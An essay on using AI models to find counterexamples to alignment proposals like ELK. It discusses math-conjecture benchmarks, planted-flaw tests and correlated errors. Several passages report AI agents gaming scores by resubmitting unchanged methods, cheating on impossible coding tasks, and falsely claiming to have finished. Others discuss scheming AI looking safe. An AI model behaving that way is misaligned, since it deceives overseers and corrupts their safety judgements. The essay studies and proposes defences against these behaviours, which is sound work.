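Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, deliberately gave their AI agents problems that experiments can check. They chose failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) for three reasons. Many of these failures already had public benchmarks, unlike hard-to-supervise tasks such as ELK. Progress on them depended on scarce human time. Work on them was also comparatively safe to automate, because flawed human judgement was less likely to miss an agent's mistakes.

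In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a post on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the last point more strongly, writing that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because language models grade some of the tests.

Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

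$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't score well while neglecting a benchmark. For all ten failures, the top method also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

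A breaker that could run experiments would have more evidence than one working on paper, but it could also misuse them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. A breaker could similarly repeat a noisy test until an honest reporter looked dishonest. Retraining until a reporter really did turn out dishonest would be legitimate, since a worst-case failure needs to happen only once, but the breaker should report how many attempts it took.

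Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. A breaker could help by describing a new failure precisely enough for someone to build a test for it, as Roger and colleagues did with the vault. Agents could then look for training methods that pass the test. Researchers can score those methods because they can check whether the diamond is in the Python list. ELK is about cases where nobody can check, so people would still have to judge whether a method that works on the list would work in a real vault.

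## Whether a counterexample is new and meets the proposal's intent

Someone who says that every prime number is odd has forgotten about 2. The number 2 disproves the claim, but they can fix it by adding "greater than 2", which is what they meant. Pierre de Fermat, on the other hand, really believed that every number of the form $2^{2^n}+1$ is prime. The first five are, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, is 641 times 6,700,417. Anyone who doubted Fermat would have tried that number next, so what was new was Euler's argument that it had a factor, rather than the number itself.

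There are therefore three separate questions to ask about a counterexample: whether the object is new, whether the argument is new, and whether the counterexample defeats the proposal as its author meant it. For an alignment proposal, the object is the test case and the bad behaviour in it. The argument is mainly the reason training would select that behaviour.

### Two hundred random conjectures

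The best evidence on these questions comes from mathematics. Famous disproofs show what models can do at their best, not what they usually do, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested models on a random sample of conjectures. They started with 3,030 conjectures from recent preprints that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as open. They removed papers whose main category wasn't mathematics and conjectures that GPT-5.4 classified as not open, which left 1,924 conjectures. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate.

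The model had to give one of three verdicts: proof, counterexample or unresolved. Jenne and colleagues told it that "unresolved" was acceptable and that a claimed solution with a gap in it would be far worse. Only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass, where a stronger model tried again:

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
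| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| All | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

In the first pass, the model had the whole paper and could search the web. It ran a median of 18 searches per conjecture, and some responses seemed to focus more on the literature than on the problem. In the later passes, the model had no web search. It received the conjecture, the definitions it needed and the earlier attempts, which it was told to treat as untrusted notes. The median attempt cost under $2 in every pass.

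A new instance of the same model then checked each of the 125 solutions, and 84% passed. This rate isn't comparable with the 32% of counterexamples that human raters accepted in the study of definitions, because no expert checked the solutions. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

### Old objects

For each counterexample, Jenne and colleagues also asked a new instance of the model that had produced it how novel it was. The reviewer had to assume that the counterexample was correct, search for earlier appearances, and put the object in one of four classes:

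- off-the-shelf, if a specialist would have it on a standard list of things to try;
- standard construction, if ordinary methods in the field would produce it from off-the-shelf examples;
- nontrivial modification, if its ingredients are known but it needs a choice that a specialist wouldn't find by routine search;
- genuinely novel, if it doesn't reduce to known ingredients.

In a separate item, the reviewer had to say whether showing that the object violates the conjecture was routine or the difficult part.

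About 60% of the verified counterexamples from the first two passes were off-the-shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six were nontrivial modifications, and the arguments for them were more often non-routine. Those five are less than a tenth of the just under 60 counterexamples that passed review.

GPT-6 Astra Pro may be more inventive than the earlier models, but two other differences could also explain its results. The third pass included only conjectures that had already resisted two attempts, so most of those with easy counterexamples were gone. Each model also graded its own counterexamples, and GPT-6 Astra Pro may have been more lenient in judging what a specialist would miss. Giving Astra Pro a fresh sample of conjectures and having the same reviewer grade every pass would help separate these explanations.

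Many published conjectures were refuted by objects on a specialist's standard list. This may be because, as Jenne and colleagues suggest, nobody has seriously attempted some of the conjectures in papers, or their authors expect them to be manageable. In nine cases where the model gave a proof, a revised or later preprint had already settled the conjecture, even though two models had screened the sample for conjectures that were no longer open. In three of the nine, the model also gave an argument of its own.

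Lists of open problems kept by people have the same trouble. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier, but they were still listed as open.

### Literal counterexamples

One model disproved a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another used a graph with one vertex and no edges, and called this a "literal counterexample". Such cases disprove the conjecture as written, but the author very likely did not mean to include them. The models' responses often seemed to reflect this. Some had a paragraph headed "Scope", where the model wrote that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then listed amendments that would rescue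 it. Jenne and colleagues suspect that in at least some cases the amended version was what the author had meant.

The reviewers blamed imprecise wording for a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two passes. In one case, the model used a different convention from the author's. In another, the author left out a standard condition on the geometric objects.

Jenne and colleagues had told the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, so the instruction alone evidently doesn't prevent this. Part of the problem is that authors state assumptions in the introduction, or leave them out because everyone in the subfield knows them. For the later passes, Jenne and colleagues had a model extract the context a solver would need. They revised its instructions and tried stronger models, but a reviewing model still often found the extract insufficient. Bloom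 had to do this work by hand, choosing the most sensible version when Erdős stated a problem ambiguously.

A run of the three passes also ended once it produced a counterexample, so if that counterexample refuted only the conjecture's literal wording, nobody tested what the author meant. If a model can list the amendments that would rule out its counterexample, it could adopt the most plausible one and look for a counterexample to the amended conjecture.

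A breaker should do this with alignment proposals. Suppose a proposal for the SmartVault never says that the vault has working sensors. A breaker could point out that without sensors the predictor has nothing to forecast, so the reporter learns nothing. This counterexample also belongs to the trivial group, and the builder would fix the proposal by adding a sentence.

But the builder shouldn't dismiss every objection that looks like a loophole. A mathematician's readers will supply a missing condition, whereas gradient descent lowers the loss as the developers wrote it. If the reporter can get a low loss by exploiting a term in a way the builder never thought of, that is a real failure story. An objection of this kind counts when the gap is in the training itself and not just in the builder's description of it. The absent sensors are a gap in the description, while a penalty that the reporter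 can avoid by scrambling its code is a gap in the training.

### When a model grades itself

Jenne and colleagues acknowledge that the solver and the reviewer may make the same mathematical mistakes. The reviewer is a new instance that did not write the answer, but it has the same training as the solver, so it may accept a false lemma that the solver used. The researchers looked through the reviews by hand for obvious problems and left expert verification to others.

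Self-grading is probably even less reliable for judging novelty and intent. A reviewer that doesn't know what specialists routinely try may call a standard example novel, although web search helps. To judge intent, the reviewer has to work out what the author meant from the same text that may have misled the solver. The obvious remedy is to ask the author, which would have been hard for 200 papers by strangers but is easy in the builder–breaker game, where the builder is a participant.

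### The famous disproofs of 2026

The sample leaves out the results that first made people think of models as breakers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and that Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* adds two conjectures that were settled within a week of each other in July, the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture after 30 years and the Maxwell conjecture after 153. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, including the first non-sofic group (roughly, a group that permutations of finite sets can't approximate). The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000.

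The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was new, and it didn't rely on an overly literal reading, since mathematicians had known exactly what the conjecture says for decades. It says that if a map is given by polynomials and a certain determinant (the Jacobian) is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse that is also given by polynomials. To check a proposed counterexample, a reader can confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which rules out any inverse. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) says that this check was quick and that the difficulty lay in finding the counterexample among so many possibilities.

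The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum number grows only barely faster than $n$. Disproving this requires arrangements for larger and larger $n$, not just one, and a proof that they all have enough pairs. The argument is therefore a much larger part of the work than it is when a single example is enough.

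Results from October and November 2026 don't support the idea that models have a special talent for finding counterexamples. In August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) observed that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved were solved with counterexamples, which suggested that they might have such a talent. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classed 78 (21%) of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October as counterexamples. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

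By contrast, 56% of the solutions that models proposed for the random conjectures were counterexamples. The choice of problems probably explains most of the difference. People have already tried the standard examples on famous problems and repaired the wording, but they haven't done this for a conjecture from last month's preprint. If so, a new alignment proposal is much closer to the random conjectures than to the Jacobian conjecture, because it is recent, its author wrote it in ordinary prose, and perhaps three people have tried to break it. Models will probably find counterexamples to such proposals often, and many of these will be standard examples or rely on the proposal's literal wording.

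The shares also depend on what people count as a counterexample. Gowers points out that logical form doesn't settle this. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the claim that exceptions go on forever by finding a number $N$ beyond which there are none, but nobody calls $N$ a counterexample. People use the word when they had good reason to believe the claim that was refuted. Few experts firmly believed that all groups were sofic, so Gowers would say that OpenAI had found the first example of a non-sofic group. By this standard, a story that defeats yet another ELK proposal is somewhat less of a counterexample, since people now expect one.

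### New ideas or old ones in new places

Mathematicians disagree about how original these results are. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 of OpenAI's October papers with clever new ideas, and expects people to do much more with them once they understand them. But Aaronson wrote this within days of the release, before anyone could have studied all the papers. In August, Gowers described a different reaction to earlier results, in which experts are amazed at first but on closer inspection decide that a suitable person with a small hint could have found the approach quite easily.

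A solution can use an old trick and still be creative. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems with no obvious connection. The trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat up close) with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. Although the trick was old, Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

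The October release also shows that a result can be proved correct before anyone knows whether it addresses the intended problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A reader can sometimes check this in minutes. For example, the formal statement of a new theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

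This evidence supports the conclusion that models can find new counterexamples where checking is exact. In those cases, a model can try an enormous number of candidates and discard the failures, and everyone interprets the claim under attack the same way. An ELK proposal has no exact check for discarding failed candidates, and people can interpret its claims differently.

### How a breaker searches

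Gowers lists eight ways to look for a counterexample. Models know a great deal and work fast, so he expects them to do well when the best method is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. Examples are going through the standard examples, and picking an object at random and showing that it probably has the right property. Three other methods depend more on sensing whether an approach is getting anywhere, which Gowers calls having a "nose". All eight are about mathematics, but those three have fairly close counterparts in ELK.

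One way to find a counterexample is to leave it unspecified and start proving that it works, so that the proof shows what properties it needs. A breaker would begin with the reason training selects a reporter, such as that it takes less computation than honest translation, and let that determine how the predictor must reason. A second way is to try to prove that the proposal works, find the step that the whole proof depends on, and attack that step. The third is successive approximation, which means making a guess, working out why it fails, and correcting it. Christiano did this when his story about an AI that simulates every atom turned out to be impossible and he replaced the atoms with concepts that people don't share.

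A breaker that only goes through the published objections uses the method that is easiest for models. Explicitly asking it to use one of the other three methods might produce less familiar stories, though this is a guess.

Gowers thought in August that models hadn't yet developed a sense of which approaches were promising, and described GPT-5.6 Pro repeatedly claiming to have reduced a problem to a narrower one without making obvious progress. Jenne and colleagues similarly found that unresolved attempts read as though the model had nearly finished, but neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements proved in it predicted whether the next pass would succeed. Gowers expected models to improve quickly, and the October results, most of which weren't counterexamples, suggest that they did.

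### A test for alignment proposals

One could measure novelty in alignment much as Jenne and colleagues did in mathematics, but with people as the judges. The test might go like this:

1. Collect proposals written after the model's training cutoff, ideally before their authors publish them. Each builder also writes down, in private, what the proposal assumes and which weaknesses they already know about.
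2. Before anyone sees the model's output, experts list the known objections to each proposal and its family.
3. The model attacks each proposal without web search and may answer that it found nothing. Human researchers attack the same proposals under the same rules.
4. An editor puts all the stories into the same four-part format and removes signs of who wrote them.
5. Experts decide whether each story is valid, and the builder's private notes settle whether it meets the proposal's intent.
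6. Experts sort the stories that remain into restated, adapted and new.

A restated story gives the same reason for selection as a known objection and applies to the new proposal without further argument. An adapted story uses a known reason but needs an extra step to get past something in the proposal. A new story gives a reason that isn't on the list. When experts disagree, they can ask whether the repair that stops one story would also stop the other.

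These classes are coarser than those for mathematics. "Restated" corresponds roughly to "off-the-shelf", and "adapted" covers both standard constructions and nontrivial modifications. Finer distinctions would be hard to defend because experts struggle to agree even on whether a story is valid.

Because of the training cutoff, the model can't be repeating an objection to that particular proposal from its training data, but it could be repeating one to a similar proposal, so the test also needs the list. Even then, as Gowers says about mathematics, nobody can be sure that an idea that looks like the result of deep thought isn't somewhere in the training data. Each new model would also need newer proposals, since the old ones could be in its training data. The dataset behind the 200 conjectures solves this by adding new preprints every week, and someone could collect alignment proposals in the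 same way.

Human entries provide a baseline for judging a model's, because people rarely produce new counterexamples either. Most entries in ARC's contest repeated known ideas. Without that baseline, a model that produced one new counterexample in fifty might look poor.

Because new stories are rare, the test also takes a lot of expert time. If 5% of valid stories were new, a sample of 60 would contain none about one time in twenty. If only a third of the model's stories are valid, experts would have to judge about 180 to find those 60, in addition to the human entries.

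Apparently nobody has published such a test.

### Sorting four stories

The following proposal, like the numbers in it, is invented. The vault has a north camera and a south camera. Developers train a separate predictor to forecast each one, and give each predictor its own reporter. People label the easy plans, in which both cameras clearly show what happens. On the unlabelled plans, developers penalise the two reporters for disagreeing:

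$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{share of unlabelled plans with disagreement}$$

The builder reasons that honest reporters should agree more often than dishonest ones, because there is only one truth, while a plan can fool one camera without fooling the other. A model writes four stories.

In this counterexample, the cameras stand side by side, so any plan that fools one also fools the other, and the second reporter adds nothing. This relies on a literal reading of the proposal. The builder obviously meant cameras with different views, which is also written in the private notes.

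**Each reporter says what a person watching its own camera would believe.** This is the human simulator, word for word, and it fails here because the two reporters disagree and are penalized when a plan fools only the north camera. If this happens on 5% of the unlabelled plans, while honest reporters disagree on 2%, training favors the honest reporters over this pair. The experts would mark the story invalid before considering whether it was new.

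**Both reporters say what a person watching both cameras would believe.** They never disagree, so they incur no penalty, but they are wrong whenever a plan fools both cameras. This counterexample counts as adapted. The idea of simulating people is old, but the breaker has to add that the north predictor contains enough information to work out what the south camera will show. If each predictor had forecast both cameras, the breaker would not need this step, and the counterexample would only be restated.

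**The penalty applies to honest answers.** A thief swaps the diamond where the north camera can't see, and a faint shadow that no person would notice crosses the south camera's picture. The south predictor has to infer the swap to predict the shadow correctly, but the north predictor never infers it, so the honest answers are "swapped" from the south reporter and "safe" from the north reporter. This disagreement accounts for the 2%. A south reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" whenever the north predictor would have missed the swap, even though its own predictor has inferred it.

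| Pair of reporters | Disagreement on unlabelled plans | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2% | $0.02\lambda$ |
| Each simulates a person at its own camera | 5% | $0.05\lambda$ |
| Both simulate a person at both cameras | 0% | 0 |
| Honest, except about swaps that only one predictor has inferred | 0% | 0 |

The breaker still has to explain how the south reporter could identify the swaps that the north predictor misses, perhaps by checking whether a swap would be visible from the north side. If that explanation works, the experts may still disagree about whether the fourth story is adapted or new. It resembles ARC's reply to the continuity proposal, which also described a penalty that falls on the honest reporter, but here the cause is that the two predictors have different information. The experts can use the question about repairs to decide. The builder could let reporters answer "I can't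 tell" and penalise only contradictions. That repair stops the fourth story but doesn't fix the continuity proposal, so the story counts as new. The builder then has to prevent reporters from answering "I can't tell" just to avoid a penalty.

### What a known objection is worth

This test arguably rewards the wrong thing, because a builder wants to know whether a proposal fails, even if the reason is already known. A model that had produced the objection about hidden messages while entrants for the ELK prize were still writing could have saved many of them a lot of work. Off-the-shelf counterexamples in mathematics are useful for the same reason, since the people who made those conjectures presumably hadn't tried them. Applying a known idea correctly can also take real skill, as Sauer's reaction suggests.

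The argument against using a model to restate known objections is that ARC could already do this. It had the list of objections in 2022 but lacked a proposal that survived them or a reason to think that none could. A builder who knows the list will design around it, as the builder with two cameras did. Raising the plain human simulator story is then worse than useless, because it is familiar enough to sound right. A model that can only restate objections would therefore help least with the proposals most likely to work.

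Both arguments seem right, but for different builders. A model that reliably raised the right known objection would be a very good tutor for someone new to ELK, and its objections would need testing only for validity and intent. For ARC, only adapted and new stories would be of much use. The same test can score both cases by counting the valid objections that aren't already in the builder's private notes. A newcomer to the two-camera proposal might learn something from both the third and fourth stories, while someone who had judged the ELK prize would probably have the third in their notes already.

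## What false alarms cost and what a model's silence shows

When a breaker raises a bad objection, somebody has to spend time finding out that it is bad. Missing a flaw can do more harm, because the builder may take the breaker's silence as a sign that the proposal works.

### The cost of checking

In *The Counterexample Game*, 96 of the 300 human verdicts were acceptances. The model judge, Opus 4.5, accepted 180 of the 300, including 84 of the 96 that humans accepted. If the human verdicts are right, a researcher who reads only what Opus accepts raises the valid share of their reading from 32% (96/300) to 47% (84/180) and keeps 88% (84/96) of the valid counterexamples.

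At the 5 to 15 minutes per critique that raters needed for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 100 objections would cost a researcher this much time:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to read | 100 | 60 |
| Valid objections among them | 32 | 28 |
| Total time | 8–25 hours | 5–15 hours |
| Time per valid objection | 16–47 minutes | 11–32 minutes |

The filter saves 40% of the reading and loses four valid objections. It helps less when the breaker is worse. Opus accepted 88% of what the humans accepted and 47% of what they rejected, so its approval multiplies the odds that an objection is valid by about 1.9, whatever the odds were before. If only 5% of the objections are valid, 9% of those that pass the filter are valid, and the researcher spends one to three hours per valid objection. A builder with a mature proposal may well see a similarly low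 share of valid objections, since the share in the study fell as the models repaired the obvious faults.

### One find among thousands

One contributor to Ought's 2022 dataset wanted a model to scan everything written about alignment for shaky inferences and questionable assumptions. The contributor thought a very low success rate would be acceptable, because a single real discovery might change the whole field and would be worth reading thousands of false positives to find.

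Reading 3,000 objections at 5 to 15 minutes each would take 250 to 750 hours, or between six weeks and more than four months of full-time work. That is a short time to spend on a discovery that changes the field, but recognising the discovery is harder. A reader who wrongly accepts 1% of the bad objections will finish with about 30 false discoveries and perhaps the real one. A filter like Opus would halve the reading but has a one in eight chance of discarding the real discovery.

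I think the contributor's argument works for assumptions that much other research depends on, especially if someone can quickly confirm a reported mistake. It is much weaker for an ordinary ELK proposal. People already expect such a proposal to fail, so one more counterexample is rarely worth months of an expert's time.

People also lose patience with tools that raise too many false alarms. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, collected feedback on OpenAIReview, a public tool that comments on research papers. Users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. They complained most often about false positives and minor nitpicks, although the tool's prompt includes an instruction to check first whether the surrounding text resolves a concern.

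### What silence is worth

In the ELK game, a strategy is ready for experiments once nobody can break it on paper despite trying hard. This rule is only as good as the breakers. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposal is flawed before anyone attacks it, and $d$ the probability that the breaker finds the flaw if there is one. Assume that experts reject every false objection, so that a sound proposal always survives. If the breaker finds nothing, the probability that the proposal is flawed is

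$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 90 out of 100 proposals are flawed, and the breaker catches 63 of them (70%) and misses 27. If it also finds nothing wrong with the 10 sound proposals, then 27 of the 37 proposals it passes, or 73%, are flawed.

Running the breaker more often may or may not help:

| Attempts that found nothing | Chance that the proposal is flawed |
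|---|---|
| None made | 90% |
| One | 73% |
| Five independent attempts | 2% |
| Five attempts with the same blind spot | 73% |

In the last row, the model finds the same 70% of flaws on every attempt, so the four extra attempts find nothing new.

Real models are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a model can never find 20% of flaws and has an 87.5% chance of finding each of the others on each attempt, for an overall chance of 70%. The chance that the proposal is flawed then stays above 64%, however many times the model fails to find a flaw. Repeated attempts alone could bring that chance below 10% only if the share of flaws the model can never find were about 1% or less.

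Filtering also makes silence less informative. If a filter discards 12% of the valid objections, the breaker's effective detection rate drops from 70% to about 61%, and a proposal still has a 78% chance of being flawed after one attempt that reports no objection.

A model's silence is even weaker evidence that a proposal is sound if the builder has used the same model to improve it. If the builder repairs faults until the model finds no more, a proposal with a flaw the model can't detect will pass just as surely as a sound one. The builder would learn more from a different breaker that had no part in the repairs.

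All this assumes that a model will report when it has found nothing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported, in 29% of samples, that it had finished. A breaker faces an impossible task whenever the proposal is sound, so it may invent an objection. Experts who reject that objection then have to judge whether the model searched thoroughly and found nothing or barely searched.

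### Planting flaws to measure detection

Researchers can estimate a breaker's detection rate by hiding known flaws and counting how many it finds. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Some of the errors were natural mistakes by GPT-4, and others were deliberate. For the science questions, experts edited most of the flawed solutions to make them convincing to a non-expert with time to search the internet. For the programming problems, GPT-4 inserted a bug into each program, and the researchers kept 325 programs in which it then failed to notice the bug.

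Models had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. Detecting a flaw and identifying it turned out to be different abilities. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. A test of breakers should therefore give credit only for naming the planted flaw.

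One part of the programming dataset contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Human experts scored only 26% at identifying the faults in these arguments, and models also did badly, though the experts disagreed so much that some cases may be ambiguous. Someone checking a breaker's work who already believes that the proposal fails could easily let a bad argument for that conclusion pass.

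The best models of early 2025 matched or beat the expert baselines on most of these datasets. Later tests hid errors in whole research papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to insert errors that invalidate a key claim, producing 713 pairs of a paper and an error. GPT 5, the best of five models, included the error among its three most suspicious passages 19% of the time and among its top ten 39% of the time. Checking ten passages per paper instead of three about doubles the detection rate, but each additional error found requires checking about 35 more passages.

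Newer systems do better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them with a single prompt and 72% as part of OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Six models together found 83%.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) hid 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no new errors, although Litvak didn't try settings that would make its answers more varied. Together, all the systems found 93.

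A detection rate of 71% is close to the 70% in the example above, and the reruns suggest that repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same errors rather than miss independently. Using different models helps a lot, but their misses aren't independent either. If the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would be less than 1 in 6,000, but seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system. With a 93% detection rate and the same 90% prior, there would still be a 39% chance of a flaw if every system found nothing.

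All seven missed errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a plan published before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. No system flagged either omission. This is worrying for alignment because the flaw in a proposal is often a situation its author never mentions.

Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers for about $3, and nobody checked the ones that didn't match a planted error. At ten minutes per comment, checking all 512 would take about 85 hours.

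### Planting flaws in alignment proposals

Nobody seems to have run such a test on alignment proposals, but one would be fairly easy to make. For example, the invented two-camera proposal penalises two reporters for disagreeing about plans that people haven't labelled. A tester could change "haven't labelled" to "have labelled". The penalty would then do nothing, because any two reporters that fit the labels already agree on those plans. The original penalty discouraged reporters that each say what a person watching one camera would believe, but in the altered proposal they would be a valid counterexample again. The breaker would get credit for finding this flaw, and experts would judge its other objections separately, because the original proposal also had flaws.

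Planting 50 flaws would give only a rough estimate. If a breaker found 35 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. If it then found no flaw in a new proposal, the chance that the proposal is flawed would be between 63% and 80%.

The larger uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble real ones. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the most dangerous flaw in a new proposal may be one nobody has thought of. Litvak considered correcting for this in psychology by scaling up the number of errors that models find in real papers. If models catch only 10% of some type of error, there are presumably ten times as many as they report. But this doesn't work for a type they never catch, because there are no reported errors to scale up.

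### Why the errors may be correlated

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that shared errors could make a dangerous AI look safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine agents that help align their own successors. At each stage, people combine the agents' research to estimate the probability that the next AI is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Each piece of research might contain an error that nobody notices, and even if every piece is sound, people might combine them wrongly.

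Human research has both problems, but the paper gives several reasons to expect worse from AI. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so may not look for. They can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush, and eventually they may use arguments that no human can follow. Copies of a model also share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

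The paper's main example is a set of ten research papers that each suggest the next AI isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. To see how much this could matter, suppose scheming is 50% likely at first. Each result is certain to look reassuring if the AI isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is. If the ten results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to

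$$\frac{(1/2)^{10}}{(1/2)^{10} + 1} \approx 0.1\%$$

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten results would look reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 17%. Someone who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100, although each paper reported its own result correctly.

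Ten breakers that report no counterexample could mislead a builder in the same way. If they all assume that a predictor's concepts resemble human ones, none will describe a test case in which the concepts differ. Some correlations are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. According to the paper, others are hidden, and results can be linked as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

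There is some evidence that copies of a model produce similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. But the agents were competing for a score, so they may have converged on that technique because it worked. People converge too, as the overlapping entries for the ELK prize showed.

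In most fields, people eventually discover shared mistakes when a prediction fails or a product breaks. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) points out that this requires tasks where people can safely try something, see what happens and adjust. A software company can learn how good its code reviewers are from the bugs customers report, but nobody can safely learn how good a breaker is by deploying the proposals it failed to break, so planted flaws matter more.

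### Replies to the argument

One critic of the paper thought it overemphasized false confidence. The critic argued that people know AI research contains mistakes, even if they can't tell where, so they will give it less weight. The main result would be lost productivity, with millions of AI-written papers changing people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. By the same reasoning, a sensible builder who doesn't know a model's detection rate will barely move from 90% when the model finds nothing, and so will learn little but won't be misled. This seems right for careful readers, but a builder who wants the proposal to work may read the result less carefully.

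Another researcher agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. When people notice that the models share a mistake, they can change the prompts to avoid it, though this only works for mistakes they can recognise. For example, if every breaker assumes human-like concepts, they can tell the next one not to.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems suggested measuring coverage, meaning which of the relevant situations the testers have tried. For ELK, a researcher could start with the nine features of a test case that ARC listed for its contest and require the breaker to report an attempt for each. A report of finding nothing is more informative if it describes how the breaker tried all nine, though the attempts could still be poor. The engineer accepted that coverage doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence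 and can never be complete.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers dividing hard questions into easier ones that people can judge. A judge might ask separately whether a bad reporter fits the labels and whether it takes less computation than an honest one. But some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods don't cover how to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

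The paper also proposes a harder planted-flaw test. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team uses agents to help catch them. The team hiding the errors can look for the other side's blind spots, whereas Litvak spread errors evenly across categories. For alignment proposals, the first team could keep only the flaws that one breaker repeatedly misses, then give them to breakers from other companies. The share those breakers find would show how much a second opinion helps when the first model has found nothing.
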